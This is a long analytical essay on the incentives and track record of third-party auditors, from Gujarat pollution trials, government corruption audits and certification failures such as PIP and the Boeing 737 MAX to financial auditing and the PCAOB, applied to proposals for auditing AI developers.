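Suppose a developer is worth $10 million in future profit to its auditor, and the auditor has a 40% chance of losing that business if it honestly reports a failure. Honesty then costs the auditor $4 million on average. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being exposed and exposure would cost $30 million, the expected penalty is only $1.5 million, so the auditor passes the developer. If re-checks raise the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected penalty rises to $6 million, and reporting the failure becomes the less expensive choice.

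If a regulator assigns auditors at random each year, an unfavourable report has no effect on an auditor's future work, so *q* falls to zero and even a small risk of exposure favours honesty. A fixed fee, preferably from a common fund, stops developers from rewarding leniency with a bigger contract and stops auditors from competing to do the cheapest job. Neither measure makes auditors work hard, because they can still save $1 million by barely looking. Only re-checks, or some other risk of exposure, make that unprofitable. Researchers tried roughly this combination of random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

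The Illinois ban on tying payment to the audit's result leaves *q* in place, because a developer can pay the fee in full and hire another auditor next year. The auditor must also list its conflicts of interest in the report. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that disclosing conflicts can backfire, because readers don't discount the advice enough and the adviser feels freer to exaggerate.

Dranove and Jin conclude that competition and reputation may not keep auditors honest without regulation. For example, many American states have required car owners to get a certificate that their exhaust is clean, and an inspector known for easy passes could attract more business. Even when every auditor is honest, competition can distort results if developers can choose which result to publish. Suppose each honest auditor has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that quietly commissions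 three independent audits and publishes the best one then has a 66% chance of a clean report despite the flaw. Brundage and colleagues propose standardised terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

A certifier with valuable future business has more to lose from a scandal. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) describes a model by Roland Strausz in which certifiers who care little about the future have to charge higher fees to remain credible. Future business only helps if it is spread over many clients, so that none of them can threaten to take much of it away. There are few frontier developers, so any one of them could be a large part of an auditor's income.

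*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a more elaborate design for auditing add-on packages for language-model agents. A system picks auditors at random, each puts down a deposit, and those who vote against the majority verdict lose money. In a simulation with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, the fully honest ones increased their stake from 100 to 189 units over 600 rounds, while the malicious ones lost nearly everything. Auditors who were right 80% of the time also gained, so the scheme tolerated ordinary mistakes. But it assumes that most auditors are honest and that the majority is right, so if most auditors share a blind spot, it penalizes anyone who reports the problem they missed.

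### Formal models of AI audit markets

The two comparisons above treat developers and auditors separately, but each responds to the other. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models both at once, in a market where AI companies must use licensed private verifiers and everyone gradually imitates whoever is doing well. Verifiers can be careful, which costs them 1 extra unit, or lax, which means they detect nothing. Companies see which kind of verifier they have before deciding whether to cut corners.

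In the model, paying verifiers a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails. Many companies learn to act safely only when their verifier is careful, so a careful verifier earns no bounty and ends up with a payoff of −1. A lax verifier also catches nobody, but it has spent nothing on checking and ends up with 0, so verifiers become lax and companies cut corners.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every verifier but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2, a careful verifier whose companies act safely ends up with 0.2. A lax verifier ends up with 0 because it loses its payment when the government discovers what it missed. Verifiers therefore do better by being careful, which leads companies to act safely. The FRONTIER Act's rule that a verifier loses its licence over unsafe models it approved works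 in much the same way, although the verifier could lose its whole business instead of one payment. Bova and colleagues worry that penalties this severe could discourage anyone from becoming a verifier.

The same payment is much less effective in a market where companies already cut corners. If two competing companies do so whatever their verifier does, the verifier keeps its payment only by catching both. With a 60% detection rate, that happens 36% of the time, so a careful verifier expects 0.36 × 1.2 − 1, or about −0.57, and would do better to be lax. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to make careful verification worthwhile. In the model, larger payments also lead verifiers to punish some risk-taking that benefits society, though this matters less when an AI accident would do great damage to outsiders.

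The most important assumption is that the government can find out what verifiers missed. Bova and colleagues say their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently. Complaints and spot checks might be enough to catch a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But if verifiers miss the risk of a rare catastrophe, the government might not find out until the catastrophe happens, when taking back a payment would do little good. Private verification therefore reduces how much inspecting a government has to do, but it can't replace the government's own expertise.

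In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) ask why AI companies can produce so much safety documentation while harm continues. In their model, a vendor sells an AI system to an organisation that deploys it. The vendor decides how open to inspection the system will be and, separately, how much to spend on making it safer. Customers won't buy below a minimum level of openness, and the vendor meets that level exactly, because exceeding it would cost money and make penalties more likely. It then spends on safety only until another dollar of spending saves just a dollar in expected penalties. If this leaves the system less safe than would be best for society, even though it is as open as customers require, Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance.

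The deploying organisation could push the vendor for more safety effort by monitoring the system. But if switching to another vendor is expensive, it can't credibly threaten to leave, so it has less reason to collect evidence. In the paper's worked example, a system with no safety effort has a 60% chance of causing harm. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the vendor's efforts reduce that chance to 37%. Making it easier to switch reduces it to 27%, and adding strong independent audit rights reduces it to zero.

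Burnat and Davidson prove that enough independent auditing ends proxy compliance, however locked in the customer is. In the example, an audit boost of 0.42 on their scale would be enough, well below the 1.0 that produced the zero. But this is weaker support for audits than it looks, because the result follows largely from how they define auditing. Their model treats it as extra exposure to penalties that the vendor cannot influence, while critics dispute that auditors are free of vendors' influence. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge this, writing that "third-party audit can itself become proxy compliance", and that captured auditors would contribute little to the exposure. Their numbers are illustrations, not estimates from data. The theorem does establish that audits need both independence and real penalties, because the model multiplies the audit boost by the size of the penalty, so an audit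 has no effect when the penalty is zero.

### The sceptics' theory

The models assume that an audit is at least an attempt to find things out. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, questioned this in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. As Mökander recounts, Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. Auditors do look into possible fraud, but their clients and the public chiefly want reassurance, which a familiar procedure with a signature at the end can provide whether or not the company deserves it. Mökander also cites a warning from the workplace safety literature that box-ticking audits can create a false sense of security and so make accidents more likely. By this argument, a weak AI audit could be worse than none if it led a hospital to rely on a system it would otherwise have watched closely.

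Mökander partly defends the ritual, arguing that a regular and open procedure can build trust between parties with competing interests. This defence is weak when the system is unsafe, because people would then be better off without that trust. A stronger reply is that the auditor's comparison predicts rituals when nobody re-checks the work. If *r* is zero, the auditor loses nothing by giving a false pass, and people are paying only for comfort. Power's description would then fit many audits without being true of auditing as such, and changing the terms should change the behaviour.

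Brundage and colleagues, who worry about audits turning into a "checkbox exercise", propose several such changes. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. Their conclusions would expire when changes to the system undermined them. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Power's followers can fairly ask who would check that body, and Dranove and Jin raise the same problem about certifiers in general. Their exhaust example suggests a solution, because many local motor vehicle departments tested inspectors anonymously. The tester already knows the right answer, so the check doesn't depend on more paperwork. A regulator could similarly give AI auditors a system with a known flaw and see who finds it. Without tests like this, the public has no good way to tell whether audits deter harm or are only a ritual,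 because clean reports result in both cases.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's broader objection to transparency, in *Seeing without knowing*, is that people who call for it tend to assume that seeing a system means understanding it and being able to govern it. One of the ten limitations they list is that disclosure can come without any power to change what it reveals. For example, an applicant who learns exactly how the hiring software scored her may have nobody to appeal to. Disclosure can even leave her worse off if the employer now says that it was open with her and she applied anyway.

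The critics are right that information doesn't automatically create power, and their objection applies to laws that only require publication. But a regulator with full legal powers can't do much without information, so the objection is a reason to combine disclosure with enforcement rather than to give up on disclosure. Information can also help create that power. Dranove and Jin write that after a US law of 2000 required disclosure of how easily cars roll over, the disclosures fostered minimum performance standards, which Congress called for in 2005. That took five years, in an industry with an established safety regulator. Supporters of "disclosure first" for AI hope for the same sequence with a technology that changes much faster than cars.

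## Trials and case reports from pollution control, factories and medical devices

The strongest evidence on what makes outside auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed qualified staff and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

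Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator barely read the results, and manufacturers went to court to end the scheme, arguing that nobody used it. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the Gujarat High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the regulator to make sure that audit data "does not collect dust in the archives".

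### The Gujarat audit trial

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, on new terms:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
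- Engineers from independent colleges turned up unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution there.

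Auditors on the old terms reported that 7% of readings for airborne particulates were over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers'. Plants aiming to come in just under the limit would not explain this cluster, because the engineers would have found it too. The auditors also reported fewer very clean readings than the engineers did, probably because making up a reading just under the limit cost less than taking a real one.

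The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants on the new terms. This suggests that the improvement came from firms that already knew how to measure pollution and did so when their pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant, rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

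Plants on the new terms also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network that supports such trials, puts the fall at 28%. This result is much less certain than the one about honesty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

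Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because an honest audit report put them at much greater risk of severe penalties than plants slightly over the limit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

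The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another, since auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody re-checked their work. The scheme's estimated cost is roughly $1,300 per plant and its estimated benefit roughly $7,300, although the researchers warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors if the scheme ran longer. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, and software now chooses the auditors.

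### Why more inspections achieved less

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another approach that the same four economists tested in Gujarat at the same time. They doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited some plants, assigning the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The two results don't conflict, because the trials randomised different things. Assigning auditors at random stops a plant from choosing a lenient one, whereas sending inspectors to plants at random wastes many visits on plants with no serious violations. The extra inspections did find fewer extreme violators than the regulator's usual ones. When the regulator chose for itself, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. In the economists' model, inspections that the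 regulator targets itself reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator chose its targets with poor information about which plants were polluting, and honest audits could help improve that information.

A third Gujarat experiment changed the consequences of polluting but not how pollution was measured. In Surat, 344 factories already had devices that continuously sent emissions readings to the regulator. Half, again chosen at random, joined a market in which factories trade permits to pollute. According to J-PAL, they cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with factories under the ordinary rules. Both groups were continuously monitored, so monitoring alone had left a lot of avoidable pollution.

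### Village roads and town halls

The Gujarat auditors were private firms. Two well-known studies look at auditors who work for a government and have no client to please.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. He told some of them, chosen at random, that government auditors would come, which raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%. Engineers later dug up samples of each road, estimated what it had cost and compared that with the village's accounts. In villages without the guaranteed audit, about 28% of the reported spending on the main items was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this by about 8 percentage points, although estimates range from 5 to 9 points depending on the statistical method.

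Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost 20% of the money went missing. Auditors found fault with 90% of the villages, but mostly over procedure, such as lost receipts or materials bought without proper tenders. Those lapses are suspicious but not enough to convict anyone of theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The main penalty was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting and officials could have to return money in front of their neighbours. Where the village head faced an election within two years, missing spending fell to about 6%, so audits seem to have worked best where voters could soon punish the village head.

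Officials who expected an audit also gave more road-building jobs to relatives of people running the project, and the auditors didn't check who got the jobs. Officials may have done this instead of stealing materials, though Olken notes that they might also have hired relatives because they trusted relatives to work hard.

Olken also tested public scrutiny by sending hundreds of villagers invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. The invitations reduced theft from wages but had no effect on theft of sand and gravel, which made up most of the budget. Workers know when their own pay is short and have a personal reason to watch it, but they have little reason to spend an afternoon checking how deep the gravel is when everyone else who uses the road would share the benefit.

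Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 well-paid auditors examine randomly selected projects. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that had been audited before, and found about 8% less corruption in the second group. Both groups faced the same chance of a future audit, so the 8% measures only the effect of having been through one and leaves out any corruption prevented by the prospect of an audit. The paper also cites another Brazilian experiment, in which the government temporarily raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

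The sanction in Brazil was mainly legal. A past audit raised the likelihood of a police crackdown or conviction by about 20%, from a base of roughly 3%, and in the economists' model, fear of such consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* adds that the legal effect was largely confined to municipalities that had a judicial district. Audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as misfiled documents and badly stored supplies. Unlike corruption, this kind of mismanagement does not lead to prison, and fixing it takes skill and money rather than just a mayor's decision to stop.

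### What kind of auditor finds violations

Large clothing and electronics brands pay for many audits of working conditions at their suppliers, and the records offer clues about which auditors are most thorough. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audit teams reported fewer violations if they had been to the supplier before, had less experience or training, or included no women. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

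These findings are correlations. A returning team might report fewer violations because it has become friendly with the managers, or because the managers fixed what it found last time. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might also run better factories. The Gujarat trial makes auditor bias a more plausible explanation for the payment result, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from bias.

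Auditors can also be replaced too often. Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments longer than a year may be better in complicated businesses. A frontier AI company is surely a complicated business. If an outsider chose the auditor for a fixed term of several years, the auditor could learn the business without needing the company's approval to stay.

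Finding violations is useful only if factories then correct them. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, say it is unclear whether the monitoring that multinationals set up to protect their reputations can raise labour standards, and they look for conditions under which improvement is more likely.

### Three failures

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. EU law required approval from a notified body, and PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, for this role. TÜV had to check PIP's design documents and quality system. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV never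 tested an implant or inspected the purchase records that would have revealed the industrial silicone.

The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. TÜV could therefore follow the required procedure and miss a fraud that a laboratory test would have exposed. A Paris appeal court nonetheless held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. EU law now requires a surprise visit to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, which is an improvement but still allows long gaps in which a manufacturer could cheat.

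In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. Weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private labour standard that covers matters such as fire safety, child labour and working hours. The Italian firm RINA issued the certificate, which the factory paid for, and left the inspection to a local subcontractor.

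A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. No factory auditor could have predicted arson, but an auditor can check whether workers can get out of a building. Detecting a locked exit doesn't require a laboratory, as detecting the industrial silicone did. Audits for KiK, the German retailer that bought most of the factory's output, hadn't made the building safe either, so having the buyer pay for audits doesn't guarantee safety. KiK wanted cheap clothes as well as a clean report, and the workers had no say in hiring either auditor.

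**The Boeing 737 MAX.** Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, whose job was to check on the agency's behalf that the design met federal safety rules. Boeing paid their salaries, so this was not an independent audit. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

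During development, Boeing made MCAS roughly four times as powerful, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within about four seconds. The plane's reviewers therefore relied partly on an outdated description of the system and an optimistic assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

The second crash involved a different kind of failure, because by then the FAA had both the information and the legal power to ground the fleet. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them only after the second crash and pressure from other countries' regulators.

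Who paid the checker matters in all three cases, but it doesn't fully explain the failures. TÜV's task didn't include testing the product, RINA relied on somebody else's inspection, and the FAA underestimated a danger it knew about. Assigning checkers at random and paying them from a central fund would not alone have fixed any of these problems.

### Why flying is safe anyway

Despite the MAX, commercial aviation has one of the best safety records of any technology. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated that passengers' worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Supporters of AI audits often cite aviation as a model, with good reason, but outside checks are only one part of how aviation safety works.

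A manufacturer can't sell an airliner without a government certificate, and pilots and mechanics need licences. Regulators can order every airline in a country to fix a fault or stop flying a plane. After a crash, investigators independent of the airline (and, in the US, of the regulator) recover the flight recorders and publish what went wrong. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. An international treaty makes airlines pay compensation for passenger deaths up to a set amount without proof of fault. Engineers also design critical systems so that one broken part shouldn't bring down the plane, a principle Boeing violated with MCAS.

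Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes, so aviation can't show that certification or auditing works alone. It does show that an industry can recover from bad certification if it finds out quickly and has to act. The worldwide MAX fleet stopped flying within days of the second crash, and the US kept the plane grounded for 20 months. AI has much weaker equivalents, such as the brief outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Many AI failures are also harder to notice than a plane crash. For example, a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know there was anything to investigate.

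### What carries over to AI

The lesson about auditors' incentives probably applies well to AI, because it depends on auditors wanting to keep their clients more than on anything specific to pollution. Gujarat's original safeguards failed while plants chose and paid their own auditors. AI developers in Illinois will also choose and pay theirs, which is a good reason to expect trouble there. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

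Re-checking is harder to transfer to AI. Two competent engineers who measure particulates at the same chimney should get similar results in milligrams per cubic metre, so a gap as large as 7% against 59% can't be an honest disagreement. Most AI harms have no comparable unit of measurement. Two teams that test whether a chatbot gives dangerous help with biology may write different questions, try different ways around the safeguards and disagree about which answers are dangerous. If one team passes the model and the other fails it, a regulator can't tell which of them did bad work, and paying auditors for accuracy would reward them for guessing the second team's result.

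However, some of what an AI auditor checks does have a right answer, such as whether a developer ran the test it promised on the version it released, whether a given employee could copy the model's weights, or what share of women the hiring software recommended. Regulators could re-check such claims much as the engineers did in Gujarat. This favours the compliance audit in Illinois over the FRONTIER Act's more ambitious question of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, at least until there are better ways to measure that risk.

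An AI audit can be easier to re-check than a pollution audit. A plant's emissions change from day to day, whereas a second auditor can test an exact copy of the model that the first one tested, if the developer keeps it and allows the same access. But the product customers use keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so re-checking the old copy could confirm that the auditor was honest without showing that the current system is safe.

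Sanctions also differ greatly. A Gujarat plant that lost its electricity couldn't produce anything, but a large AI developer could easily afford the Illinois fines. The Brazilian result on mismanagement is another reason for caution, because many AI failures come from haste or carelessness rather than deliberate cheating. Audits might deter a developer from lying about a safety test but do little about one that runs the test badly. A developer audited for biological and cyber risks might also cut spending on risks that no auditor examines, much like the Indonesian officials who hired their relatives.

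The Gujarat trial had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. There are only a few frontier developers, and perhaps not many more qualified auditors, so choosing an auditor at random would mean little and no trial could reliably measure the effect. A trial would be more practical for ordinary AI products such as hiring software, which thousands of employers use and for which New York City already requires bias audits. The city could randomly assign auditors to half of the employers, pay those auditors from a common fund, re-check a fifth of their results and compare their reports with those for the other employers. Selection rates are easy to count, so this would be a fairly direct repeat of the Gujarat trial and would provide much better evidence about AI auditors than an analogy with industrial plants.

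## The record of financial auditing

Supporters of AI audits most often compare them with financial audits. Brundage and colleagues complain that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts do. Financial auditing has a better record than its famous scandals suggest. But auditors depend on accounting rules, courts and regulators that took about a century to develop and have few equivalents in AI.

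### How audits became compulsory

The British Act of 1844 made companies appoint auditors, but the auditors didn't have to be accountants, and no rules set out what a balance sheet should contain. Parliament made audits optional for most companies in 1856 and compulsory again only in 1900. In the intervening years, many companies hired auditors because their investors wanted audits.

In the United States, compulsory audits followed the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. A second law in 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which extended the requirement to listed companies' annual reports. Senators considered using government auditors instead. One of them asked Arthur Carter, a representative of New York's accountants, who audited the auditors,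 and Carter answered, "Our conscience." Congress left the audits to private firms that the audited companies chose and paid.

These firms check accounts against common rules, which specify, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. Companies give them access to the books because a company can't sell shares to the public without audited accounts. If the accounts in a share offering are seriously wrong, investors can sue the auditor, which must then prove that it investigated with reasonable care. The SEC can also bar an accountant from auditing listed companies.

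Many auditing rules came from failures. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported $87 million in assets, of which about $19 million did not exist. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had followed normal practice, which didn't require auditors to look inside the warehouses. The profession soon told auditors to watch companies count their stock and to ask customers to confirm what they owed.

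### What an auditor's opinion promises

In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under the accounting rules. The opinion does not assess the quality of the business, so a badly run company can get a clean opinion and go bankrupt a year later.

An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, the threshold would be $10 million, so a $3 million error could stay in the accounts. An error below the threshold can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

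The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. The textbook way to plan for this is a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%. Its tests can then miss up to 25% of material errors. If the company's checks are useless, control risk rises to 100%, and the auditor has to do enough extra testing to bring detection risk down to 10%. The inputs are professional judgements, but accountants have seen a great many companies make accounting errors, whereas nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

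Auditors must look for material fraud, but they can't promise to find it, because they test samples and dishonest managers forge documents. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% of them, fewer than employees (17%) or the media (13%). These figures understate what auditors achieve, since they leave out frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred.

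### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. It had used partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms.

Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company. This double role had become common. From the 1980s, according to Mökander, people expected auditors to advise management on its processes as well as check the accounts. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When one of Andersen's technical experts objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

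Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which suggests the firm could afford to lose it, but the partner in charge of the audit had built his career on this one client. An AI audit firm with dozens of clients could have the same problem if each developer has its own lead auditor, whose pay depends on keeping that developer happy.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save a firm that had employed about 85,000 people. The risk of being exposed and ruined had not made Andersen audit Enron honestly.

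Andersen's collapse also gave researchers a way to estimate how much fraud auditors usually miss. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had no reason to protect their predecessor's work. Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared the frauds exposed at these companies with those exposed elsewhere. They estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any given year. The comparison would be misleading if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest.

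### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to a larger accounting fraud in June 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously the next month.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars audit firms from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, such as designing their financial software. The lead partner on an audit has to hand over to a colleague after five years, although the firm can stay indefinitely. Independent directors now hire the auditor, which executives often did before. Chief executives have to certify the accounts personally and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Section 404 requires managers to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the auditor also has to give an opinion on those controls.

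The evidence behind these measures was uneven. In 2005, the legal scholar Roberta Romano reviewed the research and concluded that most studies had found no link between auditors' consulting fees and worse audits. Congress also left in place the main conflict of interest, which is that companies pay their auditors.

The Act's biggest innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. It is a private corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) explains that the board gets its money from fees on listed companies, brokers and accounting firms, and none from Congress. The board is the model for proposals to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI.

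### What the board's inspectors find

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. In 2025 its staff inspected 143 firms and examined parts of 780 audits (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The staff choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the results don't represent all audits.

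The most widely watched figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

| Auditors | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 48% | 33% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
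| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The figures for BDO and Grant Thornton come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026), and the others come from Jha. Audits of brokerage firms, which the board reports separately, did much worse, with 66% flagged for faults according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

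A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the auditing profession, counts one restatement among 312 audits that inspectors reviewed. This is reassuring, but the count leaves out any errors that nobody has found.

The fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8% is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued, and that the odds of chance explaining the fall are 1 in 14,000. The article suggests, as acknowledged speculation, that the regulator has become more lenient. Firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to contest it in private, and the board dated last year's four reports on the same day but spread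 this year's over nine weeks. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

Some of the improvement is probably real. It began before the SEC replaced most of the board, and smaller firms with less political influence also improved a lot. But the rate rose slightly at non-US firms in the global networks, and Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators around the world have found problems in a growing share of inspected audits since 2022. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the Big Four's American rate had earlier jumped from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022. Audit quality probably didn't halve in two years and then triple in the next three, so the rate must partly reflect how strict the inspectors are. An AI oversight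 body would be even harder to judge, because its inspectors would apply less settled standards.

### The board's legal position

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, in a budget bill that passed 215 to 214. TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025) reports that the Senate's parliamentarian then ruled that the measure didn't belong in a budget bill. The board therefore still exists and keeps its legal powers.

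The PCAOB has become weaker in other ways. The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, and the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. CFO Dive reports that the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In 2025, the board finalised 28 disciplinary actions over audits before its previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year (Cornerstone Research, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*).

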